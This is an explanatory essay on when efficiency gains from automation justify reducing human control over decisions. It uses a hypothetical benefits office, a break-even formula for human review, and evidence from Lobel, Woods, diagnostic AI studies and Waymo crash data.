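# When can efficiency gains in automation justify reduced human control over decisions?

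## What human control over a decision is and what it is for

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions, or to prepare decisions that people then make. Governments use these systems to distribute benefits and enforce the law, hospitals use them to spot brain haemorrhages, and armies use them to recommend targets. The systems usually work faster and more cheaply than people do, and on some tasks they make fewer mistakes. Many laws and policies still require a person to take part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require some human oversight or involvement. Involving a person takes time and sometimes makes the decision worse, so the question is when these drawbacks justify giving people less control.

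Human control means a person's actual power to shape, stop or reverse a decision. Many people have the formal right to sign off on a decision without having that power. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office whose only answer to a complaint is "that's all the computer will let me do." Oversight is narrower and means checking a machine's outputs or its overall record, with authority to correct them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

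"Efficiency gain" can also mean either making the same decisions with less time or money, or making better decisions with the same time and money. A system can do one without the other.

### A benefits office and the four stages of a decision

Imagine a benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a month for help with living costs and is considering automation. Currently, a caseworker reads each application, looks up the claimant's earnings and household, decides whether the rules allow a payment, and issues either the money or a letter of refusal. At half an hour a claim, this takes 5,000 hours a month. Claimants wait for weeks, and caseworkers sometimes refuse people who qualify or pay people who don't.

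The office is fictional, but real agencies face the same problem. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), written for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, discusses human oversight of AI in public benefits.

"Automating the claims" could mean several things. An older, very influential scale ranked systems on a single line of ten steps, so more automation meant less human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over any of these stages, partly or completely, while people keep the rest.

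At the gathering stage, the office's software would collect wage and tenancy records and put them in the file. At the analysis stage, it would add up household income, mark conflicting records and estimate the chance that the claimant doesn't qualify. At the choosing stage, it would recommend a grant or a refusal, or select one itself. At the acting stage, it would release the payment, send the letter or start recovering an overpayment. As long as a caseworker formally makes the decision, the software is decision support, even if it recommends an answer. Once a grant or refusal takes effect without anyone judging that particular claim, the office is making automated decisions.

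Automating only the last stage of a decision takes very little control away from people, as when a caseworker decides and software posts the letter. Automating an early stage can take away much more. If the software fetches the wage record of another person with the same name, a caseworker who sees only the finished file has no means of choosing well, despite having full authority over the choice. Crootof and colleagues report a criticism of European data protection law on this point, by the scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. The law restricts "solely automated" decisions with significant effects, but it applies this test to the final step, so an earlier automated step that largely settles the matter can fall outside the restriction. A fraud score that sends some claimants into a six-week queue might be such a step.

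Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." A caseworker who now reads summaries of applications instead of the applications themselves has a new job, and experience in the old one may not carry over. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate when the work is done by AI agents, programs that carry out chains of steps on their own. One agent may perform all four in one run, which makes it easy to hand over more than anyone meant to.

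### In, on and over the loop

Another set of terms describes where the person stands relative to the machine's cycle of work, or "loop". A person *in* the loop must act before a decision takes effect, while a person *on* the loop watches the system act and can step in. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described the same two arrangements for uncrewed aircraft in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). Under "management by consent", the system needs the operator's approval to act, while under "management by exemption", it begins to carry out its decision and the operator may override it.

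*Over* the loop has a less settled meaning. A company glossary, Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, uses it for strategic oversight, in which people set the framework the system operates within. The nearest academic term is "human-in-command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies to people who determine a system's high-level functioning. If nobody does any of this, people are "off the loop" or "out of the loop".

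In the benefits office, a caseworker in the loop would approve or reject each of the 10,000 outputs before it took effect. This case-by-case review would take 500 hours a month at three minutes a claim, a tenth of the present workload. A supervisor on the loop would watch decisions go out and stop any that looked odd. Managers over the loop would decide what evidence counts, which claims the software must pass to a person, and how many wrongful refusals in a month would make them switch it off.

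These positions are only a rough guide to how much control a person has. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as "in the loop", including people whom others would place on it and people who can't do what the law expects of them. They chose this broad definition because the law regularly gives people roles they can't fulfil. By this definition, a caseworker with three minutes per claim and no access to the original documents is in the loop, while a manager who reads the monthly figures and can withdraw the system isn't, even though the manager probably has more power over what happens to claimants. Even someone who is able to intervene may hesitate because, as Ito remarked, "it is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong."

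Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop begins. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. No person has been in the loop for moving a lift to the requested floor since lift operators disappeared, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Likewise, software might apply the benefit rules by itself, but people wrote the rules, picked the data and set the thresholds. Someone can therefore always claim that humans remain in control, but the claim means little unless it specifies which humans control which decision.

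### Three things "less control" can mean

If the office stopped approving each output, decisions on claims would be automated, but a supervisor could still watch them, an auditor could sample them, and a refused claimant could appeal to a person.

Or the office might keep its caseworkers as decision-makers but stop closely supervising the software they use. A caseworker asks the software to summarise a file or check a calculation, and no one inspects the summary or tells the caseworker how much weight to give it. A person still judges every claim, but has more freedom in how to use the software.

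A third possibility is that nobody outside checks the caseworker and the tool together. This would remove institutional oversight, in which an organisation or public body examines a system as a whole through approval before use, audits and appeals. It could happen even in an office where a caseworker signs every decision, and such an office might look the most carefully controlled to outsiders.

An argument for one of these changes can be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. If the office finds that its reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, it has a reason to stop case-by-case review. It also has a reason to keep auditing, since it could not have found the problem without some check on the results. If caseworkers decide better with a summary from the software in front of them, the office has a reason to let them use the tool freely, but it has no evidence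 of how well the software would do without them.

### What the control is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person in the loop to do. They argue that no one can tell whether the person is helping unless that is stated. They describe nine roles as examples. The table takes its roles from this list and applies each to the benefits office.

| Role | What a person might do at the benefits office | What an efficiency gain does for this purpose |
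|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch a wrong wage record, allow for unusual circumstances, notice refusals falling unfairly on one group | Better decisions can answer much of it; speed alone cannot |
| Resilience | Keep payments going when the system fails | Little, and cutting staff to save money may remove the backup |
| Justification | Tell a claimant why the office refused | Nothing, unless the system also produces usable reasons |
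| Dignity | Hear a claimant as a person before deciding | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrongful refusal | Fewer errors leave less to answer for, but someone must still answer |
| Stand-in | Sign, so that the office can show it did something | Nothing |
| Friction | Delay a mass cut in payments long enough for someone to question it | Speed works against it |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Savings on staff work against it |
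| Interface | Help a claimant who can't manage the form | Saved hours could pay for more of it |

Each role requires different powers. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who is there to give genuine reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but no power to change it. A person who is there to take the blame may only need to be present. If an office gives its reviewers only an approve button and a quota, they serve mainly to take the blame.

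Most people think of human control as a way to correct errors, and a case from Michigan shows why. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them with fraud, and, if they did not respond, began taking money from their tax refunds and wages. No person took part at any stage. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found a 93 percent error rate. In cases that a person had reviewed, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were wrong.

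Those figures are evidence for human review, but the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, so the reviewers may not explain the whole gap between the rates. A process that gets 44 percent of its fraud allegations wrong is also still terrible. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. At that error rate, the commitment alone would have left a great many people falsely accused.

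### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues describe the assumption that a person will supply whatever a machine lacks as "intuitive, wrong, and dangerous." They call it the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". People who make this assumption expect software to decide quickly and consistently, and a person who understands context to handle the unfamiliar cases where the software fails.

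Combining a person with software can go wrong because it creates work that neither did before. Someone now has to stay alert for rare failures, read an interface correctly and take over partway through a task. The person may slow the software down and make its results less consistent, or may follow its output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because an office buys software that outperforms caseworkers, then relies on caseworkers to spot its mistakes.

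Two of their cases show how a person can have formal control but almost no actual control. American safety regulators identified sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot shut off less than one second before impact. The driver was then in charge of the car but had no time to act. The destroyer USS John McCain had a new navigation system that had proved prone to errors. In 2017 the ship's captain switched the system to manual mode, presumably to get more control. The captain did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but the type was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The ship hit another vessel, ten sailors died, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide.

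The trap alone doesn't justify removing people from decisions. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether to delegate decisions to machines, and they cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have made mixed systems work by designing for the person and the machine together. Bad reviewers are therefore not enough reason for the benefits office to drop human review. The software alone might do worse, as it did in Michigan, and reviewers might do better if they had more time and the original documents.

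### Which purposes an efficiency gain can answer

If the office wants people only to correct errors, a sufficiently accurate machine could replace them. Crootof and colleagues note that one alternative response to worries about errors is to require better algorithms, even if that eliminates jobs. They suspect that professionals often present themselves as error-correctors because this sounds better than saying they want to keep their jobs. If errors are the only concern, the office needs to work out whether the harm that reviewers prevent outweighs what they cost and the mistakes they add.

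Fewer mistakes do not always mean better decisions. Suppose caseworkers make 800 mistakes a month: 300 wrongful refusals and 500 wrongful payments. New software makes 600, but 450 of them are wrongful refusals. Total mistakes have fallen by a quarter, while wrongful refusals have risen by half. Whether that is an efficiency gain depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't, which can't be determined from accuracy figures.

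Efficiency gains affect the other purposes of human control to different degrees. A refused claimant needs reasons to decide whether to accept or contest the refusal, and a more accurate refusal without reasons is no easier to contest. People may also find a decision less legitimate when a machine had a larger part in it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman that found this for legal decisions. But in that study, perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether the data had been gathered for the particular decision or aggregated by a third party. It may therefore be possible to address some of what people dislike about automated decisions without adding a human reviewer.

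People disagree more deeply about dignity. On the strong view that Crootof and colleagues describe, a machine that makes a significant decision about a person treats them as an object, however good the decision is, and only a human decision-maker can avoid this. If so, no efficiency gain of either kind could justify leaving such a decision to a machine. On the weaker view, a human matters because they can consider individual circumstances and let the claimant object. A prompt hearing after a refusal might then serve as well as a caseworker before it. The weaker view seems easier to defend for benefits decisions. Waiting six weeks for rent money is also an indignity, and a faster office would spare people some of that wait.

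The value of saving time depends on how the saved hours are used. If software cuts review from 5,000 hours a month to 500, the office could spend some of the 4,500 hours saved on explaining refusals and helping people who struggle with the form. With the same software, it could instead cut staff and keep the money.

How much each purpose matters depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues observe that an incoming missile has no dignity that would entitle it to a human decision about targeting it, while a defendant might deserve a human judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. Benefit claims fall at different points between these two cases. A claimant who gets the full amount on time has little need of reasons or a hearing, but one whom the office refuses, or asks two years later to repay the money, needs both.

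## The argument from better outcomes

Proponents of the argument from better outcomes say that if a machine decides better than a person, insisting on human control harms the people the decision concerns. Suppose the benefits office finds that its software makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, but keeps the caseworkers in charge. Some claimants will then go without rent money only because a person decided their claim. Proponents think the office owes those claimants a justification.

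The argument is mainly about better decisions for the same cost. Saving time supports the argument only when it helps the claimants, for instance by shortening their wait.

### Lobel's right to an automated decision

The law professor Orly Lobel, in *Automation Rights* (2024), takes the argument further than most. Lawmakers tend to require a person in the loop most firmly where the stakes are highest. Lobel finds this backwards, because mistakes cost most in exactly those places. Lobel's diagnosis is that lawmakers look at how often the technology fails and forget to ask how often people fail at the same task. The essay proposes six comparisons between machine and human, which at the benefits office would look something like this:

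1. Performance: do the software or the caseworkers decide more accurately, consistently and quickly?
2. Scale and access: which can serve more of the people who qualify?
3. Explainability: which can give a clearer account of a refusal?
4. Traceability: whose mistakes are easier to find?
5. Improvement: which is likelier to get better?
6. Liability: how well do the rules for compensating an injured claimant work in each case?

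A shorter version of the essay, *The Case for Automation Rights*, adds cost and the protection of rights such as equality and privacy to the criteria. A machine could easily be more accurate than a person but worse at explaining its decisions, and neither version has a rule for weighing one criterion against another.

Lobel derives "automation rights" from these comparisons. Where AI outperforms people, those affected by a decision would have a right to demand that AI make it, and institutions would have a duty to use AI. In some circumstances, the law would forbid a person to intervene. European data protection law gives people a qualified right to avoid solely automated decisions, but Lobel points out that no law gives them a right to demand automated ones. If the law recognized automation rights, a claimant could insist that software decide, and an office that kept using its less accurate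 caseworkers would be breaking the law.

One of Lobel's better examples is the clearing of criminal records. Many American laws let people with old convictions clear their records, but they have to do the paperwork themselves. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's argument that automation could move this burden to the state. Other examples offer weaker support for Lobel's argument. A study by Amit Haim found that algorithmic tools improved child welfare investigations, but those tools assisted caseworkers, so the study is evidence for using algorithms to support human decisions. JPMorgan's program for reading loan agreements does in seconds what took legal staff 360,000 hours a year, but the time saved doesn't show whether the program reads the agreements better.

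The best example of a duty to automate comes from aviation. Under rules called Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums, aircraft may fly as little as a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Regulators therefore require automation where a small error could cause a collision, and passengers accept it. Lobel calls this a "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule, which seems too strong. The autopilot holds an altitude, a narrow task with a target that instruments can measure. The pilots stay in the cockpit, watch the instruments and can take over, so they are on the loop. The rule is a good precedent for automating how a well-measured task is carried out, but a much weaker one for letting software decide who qualifies for help with rent.

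### Woods on bias against machines

Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people resist machines, even where machines do better, because they are biased against nonhuman decision-makers and hold them to a standard close to perfection. On this view, an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current method, not by whether it has flaws. Woods cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after researchers told them the human was less effective, and in which they would pay significantly more for one. As early as the 1950s, Paul Meehl campaigned for doctors to use statistical tables to predict how patients would behave, because the tables did better than clinical intuition. Later reviews of many studies supported Meehl, but doctors still mostly rely on intuition.

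Woods's road examples need more careful interpretation. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut down the company's programme. Crashes by human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year without any comparable response. The contrast illustrates how unevenly crashes attract public attention, but human drivers covered vastly more miles than a test fleet, so the death counts alone can't show which was safer. Woods also cites Tesla's figure of one crash for every 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous technology switched on, against one for every 492,000 miles on American roads generally. But people were supervising the Teslas, and drivers use such features mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, so the difference can't be credited to the technology alone.

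Preferring a human can also be reasonable. Woods accepts that some patients may gain from a doctor who treats them with dignity and respect, and that people sometimes trust machines too much. A patient who knowingly accepts a somewhat worse diagnosis in order to have a human doctor is making a choice about their own health, but the benefits office would be making a similar choice for 10,000 claimants who may not want it.

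### When review pays

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects human checking to become redundant as machines become better than the people who check them. Nobody expects an accountant to verify a calculator's sums by hand. Even then, Fagan leaves company directors the one job of making sure the machine still outperforms human specialists.

But a person's check can still be useful when the machine is better than the person, just as a proofreader who writes worse than the author can still find typos. Whether the check helps depends on how well the reviewer can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct outputs, and a little algebra shows how well they need to do this.

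Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and puts right, and let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses remain, which is e(1 − c) of all outputs. The reviewer also adds new errors by spoiling correct outputs, which is (1 − e)f. The error rate under review is therefore

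e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

This is lower than e only if

ec > (1 − e)f.

In words, the reviewer must correct more errors than they create.

Suppose the office's reviewers catch 25 percent of the software's errors and wrongly overturn 2 percent of its correct decisions. These rates are illustrative, though experimenters have measured real ones. The results for 10,000 claims a month depend heavily on how accurate the software is.

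| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 100 | 192 | 492 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 250 | 180 | 930 |

If the software's error rate is 4 percent, the same reviewers increase the number of mistakes by almost a quarter, because they correct 100 of the 400 errors but spoil 192 of the 9,600 correct decisions. Review breaks even when ec = (1 − e)f, where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct decisions they spoil. Solving for e gives f/(c + f), which here is 0.02/0.27, or about 7.4 percent. Below that error rate, review makes decisions worse on average.

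For review to do net good, the ratio c/f must exceed (1 − e)/e, which rises as the machine's error rate falls. At an error rate of 10 percent, reviewers must catch errors at more than 9 times the rate at which they spoil correct decisions. At 4 percent the multiple is 24, and at 1 percent it is 99. The ratio for the office's reviewers is 12.5. With Fagan's calculator, e is so close to zero that almost any false correction does net harm.

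Review also costs money. If L is the loss from one error and r is the price of one review, review is worth having only if

L[ec − (1 − e)f] > r.

At an error rate of 10 percent, the bracket is 0.025 − 0.018, or 0.007 errors avoided per claim. If a review costs 5 euros, an error must cost more than 5/0.007, about 714 euros, for the review to be worthwhile. Over the whole month, reviews cost 50,000 euros and avoid 70 errors. Wrongly refusing someone several months of rent support may well do more than 714 euros of harm, but overpaying someone by 40 euros doesn't.

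The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. In the 4 percent case, review catches 100 errors and adds 192. If the caught errors are all wrongful refusals that cost the claimant 1,500 euros each, and the added ones are wrongful payments that cost the public 300 euros each, review prevents 150,000 euros of harm and causes 57,600. The net benefit of 92,400 euros exceeds the 50,000 euros that review costs, although an office that counted only errors would abolish review because it increases their number.

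### Diagnosis

In October 2026, *Science* published some of the most striking recent evidence of a machine advantage, on MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses step by step. It selects questions about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive. This is harder than answering multiple-choice questions about a tidy summary, a task on which AI systems already score close to 100 percent. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts.

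Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system and general physicians on simulated cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. A version designed to save money scored 81 percent on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

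These very large gaps are in naming the correct diagnosis, and the study did not follow any patient's treatment or recovery. It compared the system with individual generalists, who in practice would refer many of the complex cases to specialists. All the patients in the complex cases were ill, so those cases can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose disease in a healthy person. A planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should help, because real patients will use the system while physicians assess them independently.

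Another study in *Science*, on emergency care, found a smaller advantage. Human Progress quotes the journal's news report that a language model reached the correct or a very close diagnosis in about 67 percent of early cases, compared with roughly 50 to 55 percent for physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the claim that the model had outperformed doctors "in emergency room decisions". The model had listed possible diagnoses as a second opinion and had not managed anyone's care in real time.

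Such results are a strong reason to consult the machine but a weaker reason to stop doctors from overruling it, because the Microsoft study measured physicians and the system separately. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 percent of the complex cases. By the formula, a doctor's review would reduce errors if the doctor caught wrong diagnoses at more than about five times the rate at which they overturned correct ones. The separate scores don't show whether a doctor who would solve only 36 percent of such cases alone could do that.

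### Driving

Robotaxis provide evidence from real streets, with no driver present to intervene. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, publishes crash data for 220.6 million miles driven without a human driver through March 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate of those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

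| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |

The first row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about fifty. Waymo compares the total distance to more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

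The gains vary by crash type and by city. The cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 340 expected, but 73 rear-end injury crashes, against 139 expected. One likely reason is that careful driving can keep a car from hitting others more easily than it can keep others from hitting the car. Reported injury crashes fell by 90 percent in San Francisco and 62 percent in Los Angeles.

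The company produced these figures about itself, but it used crash reports that regulators publish and methods from peer-reviewed papers. It adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and corrects the any-injury figure for crashes that people never report to the police. It can't adjust properly for the time of day. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human drivers include people who are impaired or not watching the road. Including them is fair for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace today's drivers, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Still, none of these limits seems big enough to explain a difference of 82 or 94 percent.

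The result applies only to Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that operators must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. The evidence for removing the driver from a Waymo car thus depends on a regulator that makes companies report crashes. Anyone who uses that evidence to argue for less human control over individual decisions has a reason to want more institutional oversight.

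Lobel argues for automated vehicles using a different figure, that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. Investigators studied 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and gave each one a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of all the crashes, not just serious ones. The report states that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. If a driver goes slightly too fast into a badly designed bend in the rain, the last failure may be the driver's, but a better road might also have prevented the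 crash.

Even a correct version of the 94 percent claim wouldn't prove Lobel's point, because the number of crashes people cause doesn't show how many a machine would cause in their place. The Waymo data bear directly on that question, so they are better evidence than that claim.

### What an error rate can miss

The formula requires a count of errors, so someone has to decide what an error is. Often they can measure only a proxy for what they care about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only whom the police caught. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, a tool that accurately predicts arrests will exaggerate how dangerous the residents there are. This problem is relevant to Lobel's example of COMPAS, a system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Lobel credits it with reducing racial bias overall.

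A proxy can also count a reviewer's good corrections as errors. Suppose the benefits office counts a decision as correct if it matches the documents on file. A woman qualifies for help, but the software refuses her because her employer never gave her a payslip. The refusal matches the file, so it counts as correct. If a caseworker then telephones the employer and grants the claim, that counts as wrongly overturning a correct output and adds to f. With enough such cases, an office using the formula would conclude that it should remove the reviewers, even though their corrections were right.

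Software can also reduce errors on average while making more of them for some groups. Suppose the office's caseworkers get 8 percent of claims wrong whoever the claimant is, or 800 a month. The software gets 3 percent wrong among 9,000 people with steady wages, and 13 percent among 1,000 people with irregular earnings. Total errors fall by half, to 400 (270 plus 130), but mistakes about people with irregular earnings rise from 80 to 130. These may be the people least able to bear a refusal.

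The formula can help here if the office applies it to each group. The overall error rate of 4 percent is below the break-even point of 7.4 percent, so reviewing every claim adds more errors than it catches. The rate for irregular earners is above that point. With the same reviewers, checking only those 1,000 claims would catch about 32 errors and add about 17, leaving roughly 385 in total, fewer than with full review or none. But the office can only find this out if it records errors by group.

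The office may also never learn about many of its errors. A later audit can find payments to people who don't qualify, but someone who is wrongly refused may give up, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from someone rightly refused. Suppose the software grants 7,000 claims and refuses 3,000. Audits show that 280 of the grants were wrong, and appeals reveal 48 wrongful refusals. The measured error rate is about 3.3 percent, well below break-even. But if only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, there were 480 wrongful refusals and the true rate is 7.6 percent, so the office would be dropping review when its own formula says to keep it.

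Driving does well on these tests. Injuries are close to what people care about, and someone usually notices them. Waymo also reports separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists, so readers can check whether its cars make passengers safer by putting these groups at greater risk. Benefit refusals do badly on the same tests, so a 94 percent reduction in serious crashes gives little support to automating them, even though driving and refusing benefits both involve high-stakes decisions.

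### The reply that people have the same faults

Lobel and Woods could reply that caseworkers also follow checklists that only approximate real need, treat some groups worse than others, and rarely learn what happened to the people they refused. Woods cites a study in which algorithms detected disease that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients, so comparing who bears the errors may favour the algorithm. Lobel adds that people find algorithms mysterious but imagine that they understand how humans decide.

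This reply works against anyone who lists the software's faults and concludes that a person should decide. Caseworkers also make errors that harm people, and those errors count as much as the software's. The reply works less well as a defence of the argument from better outcomes, which depends on the software doing better than the caseworkers. If the office measured both against a bad proxy, or counted only the errors that came to light, it doesn't know which is better.

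A wrong rule in the software also harms everyone it applies to, every month, whereas a careless caseworker harms only the claimants whose files they handle. Lobel could fairly respond that uniform mistakes are easier to trace and that one correction fixes them all, but that is true only if someone checks for them. In Michigan, the audit came only after the fraud system had taken people's money.

The office could settle much of this by drawing claims at random, including refusals that nobody appealed, and paying experienced staff to investigate each one thoroughly. It could then compare the decisions made by the software alone, the caseworkers alone, and the software with review against the staff's findings. The sample would have to be large. If the software got 4 percent of claims wrong, 500 claims would contain only about 20 errors, too few to tell a reviewer who catches a quarter of them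 from one who catches a third.

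## The argument from decision support and learning

Another argument for less oversight concerns tools that only advise, while a person goes on deciding. A program that helps a caseworker think about a claim seems to need less supervision than one that issues refusals by itself, especially if the caseworker learns from it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more of a decision a machine settles, the more oversight the machine needs.
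2. Decision support leaves a competent person deciding, and that person is a check on the machine.
3. A tool that also teaches makes this check stronger over time.
4. So a tool that supports and teaches needs less oversight than one that decides.

Premise 1 is plausible only when the decisions being compared have the same stakes. Software that chooses the order in which letters print makes that decision entirely on its own, yet it needs hardly any oversight. Software that only advises a social worker on whether to take a child into care could need a great deal.

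In principle, the check in premise 2 could catch most of the software's mistakes. Suppose the benefits office's software gets 4 percent of its 10,000 claims wrong, and a caseworker working alone gets 8 percent wrong. If their mistakes are independent, and the caseworker decides each claim before seeing the software's answer, the caseworker will disagree with 368 of the software's 400 wrong answers and miss 32. But the office would save no time, because caseworkers would still do all their old work, and it would also have to sort out 768 claims on which the caseworker was wrong and the software right. Real mistakes also overlap more than this calculation assumes, since a confusing wage record can mislead both. The office's reviewers, who see the software's answer first, catch only 100 of the 400.

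Premise 3 is in effect a claim about how often reviewers catch errors and how often they spoil correct decisions. They now catch 25 percent of errors and spoil 2 percent of correct decisions, so review raises the monthly total from 400 errors to 492. If they learned from a tool to catch 50 percent and spoil only 1 percent, the total would be 296. Review would then be worth having, at least if it didn't cost too much.

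### Boosting and steering

A related argument is well developed in behavioural science. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish two ways of improving people's decisions without forcing or paying them. A nudge steers people towards one option but leaves them free to choose another, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. A boost improves people's ability to choose for themselves, for example by teaching them to read medical statistics.

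Advocates of boosting think people can decide much better than policymakers often assume. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, the psychologist Stefan Herzog, who reviewed the field with Ralph Hertwig, describes boosting's aim as helping people take control of their lives. *A reply to Luc Bovens*, which defends boosting, discusses an infographic about a medical decision that leaves out the false positive rate. A reader who knows to look for that rate can notice that it is missing, while a reader who has only been nudged depends on the nudge's designer, who may have an interest in the result or may not know what the reader cares about.

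Decision support can either steer caseworkers or boost their skills. If the office's software displays "refuse" in red above the file, it steers the caseworker. If it shows how to tell a gap in someone's earnings from a gap in the records, it may boost the caseworker's skills. To find out which it has done, the office can take the software away and test how well the caseworker decides new claims unaided. Someone who has learned from the software will still do better than before they used it.

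That persistence also creates a risk. Suppose the software wrongly teaches caseworkers that self-employed claimants must show twelve months of accounts, when the rules require only three. The caseworkers will go on refusing people after the office corrects the software, and will make the same mistake on claims where they never used it. Unlike a bad recommendation, which harms one claim at a time, a bad lesson stays with the person who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Premise 3 therefore gives a reason to inspect what a tool teaches more carefully than premises 1 and 2 would suggest.

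Defenders of boosting also do not treat it as a substitute for rules. *A reply to Luc Bovens* denies that the case for boosting is a case against seatbelt laws, since even an excellent driver can have good reason to want a seatbelt.

### Machines that give moral advice

The reasons for leaving a decision with a person seem strongest when the decision is moral, and philosophers have proposed tools that would help people make such decisions better. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, adapt an idea from Roderick Firth, who analysed moral judgments in terms of how an ideal observer would react. Like Firth's observer, their adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would take the user's own principles and values into account. Someone who wanted to avoid both animal suffering and high carbon emissions might ask it what to buy for dinner.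 Giubilini and Savulescu think the adviser would respect and even enhance people's moral autonomy, because its advice would follow from the user's own values.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, begin with a much more extreme arrangement, which they call "exhaustive enhancement". People would leave moral decisions to a machine and simply obey, either because a brain implant directed their actions or because a political system punished disobedience. Lara and Deckers make five objections:

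- People don't agree on which moral theory the machine should follow. The Moral Machine project asked more than two million people about dilemmas for driverless cars and found that judgments varied considerably between cultures.
- Designers make programming errors, and hardware can fail.
- A computer is not a moral agent, because it lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires.
- Obeying a fixed system would prevent moral progress, which needs disagreement.
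- If everyone did as they were told, morality itself would die.

Current language models weaken the third objection more than the others. Lara and Deckers imagine someone used to eating mussels who finds similar-looking animals on a beach. They argue that if the animals spoke just before being cooked, the person might be moved to spare them, whereas a computer would rely on parameters its designers had fixed in advance. A current language model told that the animals had spoken would very probably treat this as important, even though nobody had programmed a rule for it. Whether the model would feel anything is a separate question, and Lara and Deckers could still insist that moral judgment requires feeling.

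The objection about moral progress is harder to answer, and it also applies to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser. A nineteenth-century slaveholder who entered their own principles might receive consistent advice about how to treat slaves. The adviser would help them most by getting them to question those principles.

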